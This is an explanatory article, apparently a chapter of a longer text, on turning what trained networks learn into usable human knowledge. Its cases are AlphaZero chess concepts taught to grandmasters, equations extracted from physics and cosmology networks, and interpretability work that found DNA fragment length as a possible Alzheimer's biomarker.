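A network can pick up a preference from lists of random numbers, but people need knowledge in a form they can use, such as worked examples, a formula or a measurement to take. The most demanding test of an account of what a network knows is whether someone who receives it can do or predict something new. Most of the evidence comes from small studies and single cases.

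### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. It combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search program that explores possible continuations. AlphaZero never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from the network. Anyone looking for new ideas in the network therefore has to screen out familiar ones.

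Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. They found candidates as follows:

1. They picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker. The best move in such positions probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training.
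2. For each position, they took the line of play that the search had chosen and several worse lines that it had also explored.
3. They calculated a vector that gives the chosen line a higher score than the worse ones at every step. The score is a weighted sum of the activations, with the vector's numbers as the weights.

Suppose the vector is (2, 0, −1). If the activations are (3, 5, 1) after the chosen move and (1, 5, 2) after a worse one, the scores are 5 and 0. Many vectors could separate the lines, so the researchers used a method that favours vectors with few non-zero entries. For plans that work by avoiding something, they required the chosen line to score lower instead.

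A vector calculated from one position may not apply to any other, so the researchers tested whether each concept could be taught. They found more positions that fitted the same vector and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in less than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. In the examples they report, students learned a concept faster from positions that fitted its vector than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

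A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on grandmasters' games and on AlphaZero's own games, and worked out the main directions in which each set varied. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than those from the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. A better fit to AlphaZero's games doesn't prove that no human player knows the concept.

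#### The lesson

All four players had held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. They first tried four puzzles for each concept without help. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Player | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
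|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But the published counts can't produce a standard error below about 0.32, so the result is less certain than the reported error suggests.

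The researchers describe no control group of players. They compared each player's score only with the same player's earlier score, whereas they had compared the student networks with others trained on random positions. The players may have learned only that the answers in this test were often strange, and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. They could have tested it by having other grandmasters study AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions between the two sets of puzzles.

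One puzzle shows the difficulty the players faced. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The benefit of the extra move is easy to miss. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose.

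The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, but nobody told the player what the concept was. The researchers describe it as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They admit that this description may not capture it, and that it isn't obvious what the examples have in common. The players were getting a feel for the concepts from examples, and came away without a statement that someone else could check.

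The players also saw only positions and moves, which are part of AlphaZero's behaviour. The vectors determined which examples they saw. Student networks learned better from examples chosen this way than from random ones, but nobody tested whether people do too.

### From a network to an equation

An equation is easier to pass on than a feel for chess positions. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, developed a way of extracting one from a trained network:

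1. They build a network out of separate parts. For simulated particles, one part takes each pair of particles and computes a few numbers called a message. The program adds up the messages that each particle receives, and another part turns the total into the particle's acceleration.
2. They train the whole network to predict accelerations.
3. They record what goes into and comes out of each part, and search for a simple formula that fits. If the message is 12 for masses of 2 and 6 at distance 1, falls to 3 at distance 2, and rises to 24 when one mass doubles at distance 1, then m₁ × m₂ / r² fits all three.
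4. They put the formulas in place of the network's parts and adjust the constants to fit the original data.

Dividing the network into parts makes the search possible. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both formulas at once means considering a billion billion combinations, while searching for them separately means considering two billion candidates.

To make the messages readable as forces, the designers also had to limit their size, which left the network little room to encode anything else. When each message contained 100 numbers, the true forces explained at most 3.6% of the variation in the main numbers. When it contained only two or three, matching the dimensions of the simulated space, the forces explained at least 94.7%.

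They then tried a problem whose formula nobody knew. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how dense the matter is around each halo from its neighbours. Their data were 215,854 halos from one simulation of the universe. The method produced this formula:

excess density = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃ × halo's mass),

e = sum over neighbours of (C₄ + neighbour's mass) / (C₅ + (C₆ × distance)^C₇).

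C₁ to C₇ are constants fitted to the data. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. The comparison somewhat favours the new formula because it has seven adjustable constants and the hand-designed one has three. Cranmer and colleagues could explain why heavy, nearby neighbours matter most, but they left explaining other parts of the formula to a later study.

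In a further test, they hid the densest fifth of the halos, repeated the process, and got a formula of the same form.

| | Error on the halos used for training | Error on the hidden halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula did worse than the network on familiar halos and much better on unfamiliar ones. Every disagreement with the network lowers the formula's fidelity, the measure of how well a TREPAN tree matches its network. But a cosmologist would prefer the formula because it differs from the network, having left out something that didn't carry over to denser halos. An extracted equation can therefore describe the world better than it describes the network it came from.

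#### Newton's law from the solar system

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and their larger moons. The researchers trained a network on 30 years of positions from NASA and kept three more years for testing. The formula search selected Newton's law of gravity from over a hundred million candidates. The network had also learned a number for each body that served as its mass, with an average error of 9.1%. When the researchers replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network.

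A similar search on the orbit transformer that Vafa and colleagues tested found no sound force law, but that model had been given far less help. Lemos and colleagues built in Newton's second law of motion, that a body's acceleration is the total force on it divided by its mass, and his third, that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. They also rotated the data at random during training, so that no direction in space was treated differently, and used the logarithm of distance because distances in the solar system vary so much. The network still had to learn the masses and how the force depends on mass and distance.

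The researchers acknowledge that the method needed this prior knowledge. Someone studying an unknown force might not know which laws to build in. The researchers also knew the right answer in advance, so the result validates the method, but no one learned new physics from it.

### Clues about disease and DNA

In biology, researchers have examined the insides of networks to decide what to measure, much as Anthropic's researchers used the verbaliser's mentions of Russian to find faulty training examples. One case, from January 2026, involves Pleiades, a network with seven billion weights built by the company Prima Mente. It was trained on human DNA and its methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and a classifier that used Pleiades's activations could detect Alzheimer's disease from these fragments.

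In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, investigated what the classifier relied on. Using probes, the researchers could recover methylation and fragment length from the classifier's activations. They then trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each of the autoencoder's features affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length, so the result suggested a new hypothesis.

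To test it, they built a much simpler classifier that used only fragment lengths. They started with 2,478 measurements, each describing fragment lengths from one region of the genome, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. They then tried the classifier on 25 people from a separate study.

| What the simple classifier used | AUC on the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
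|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Both, plus estimates of which cells the DNA came from | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The result for fragment length is encouraging, but the intervals overlap widely, and 25 people are too few to establish that it works better than methylation. The combined classifier did no better than guessing on people with Parkinson's disease (0.51), so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general.

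The test with new people also doesn't show why fragment length predicts the disease. If clinics stored patients' blood for longer than other people's, for example, the DNA might break up more, and a classifier could detect the delay rather than the disease. Goodfire says something like this might explain the result, and reports that tests on larger groups are under way. The people who found the link between fragment length and the disease also checked it. According to Goodfire, its researchers worked inside Prima Mente's team, and they published these results on the company's website.

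In a second biological case, the developers of Evo 2, a network trained on DNA, reported a sparse autoencoder feature that responded to prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA* (2026) describes an independent test of that feature on a new collection of genomes. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or responded to something else. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, it scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2. The feature's label was useful but less reliable than the original examples suggested.

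### What people had to know first, and how much came out

People already needed to know a lot to use what came out of these networks. Schut and colleagues chose the four grandmasters, who ranked in the top 0.004% of players, because they thought only players at the limits of human knowledge could learn the concepts. Biologists already knew that DNA wraps around proteins in stretches of about 147 units, or 167 with the piece linking each stretch to the next. This gave the Alzheimer's researchers a reason to take the lengths seriously and helped them decide which to measure.

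Using an equation takes much less expertise than extracting it. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can apply Newton's law, whereas each new chess player would have to work through the puzzles.

The equations also captured the largest share of what a network had learned. Newton's law replaced the entire force calculation in the solar-system network, which had little else to learn besides the masses. The dark-matter formula captured less, since its error on familiar halos was 28% higher than the network's. In chess, the researchers tested 13 of AlphaZero's concepts, and nobody knows how many others it has. The players still missed more than half of the puzzles after the lesson.

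The share is just as hard to estimate for Pleiades. The trade publication GEN reported that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with an 89% success rate, but that figure covers two diseases and isn't an AUC, so it can't be compared with the simple classifier's 0.78. A fair comparison would test both on the same new patients.
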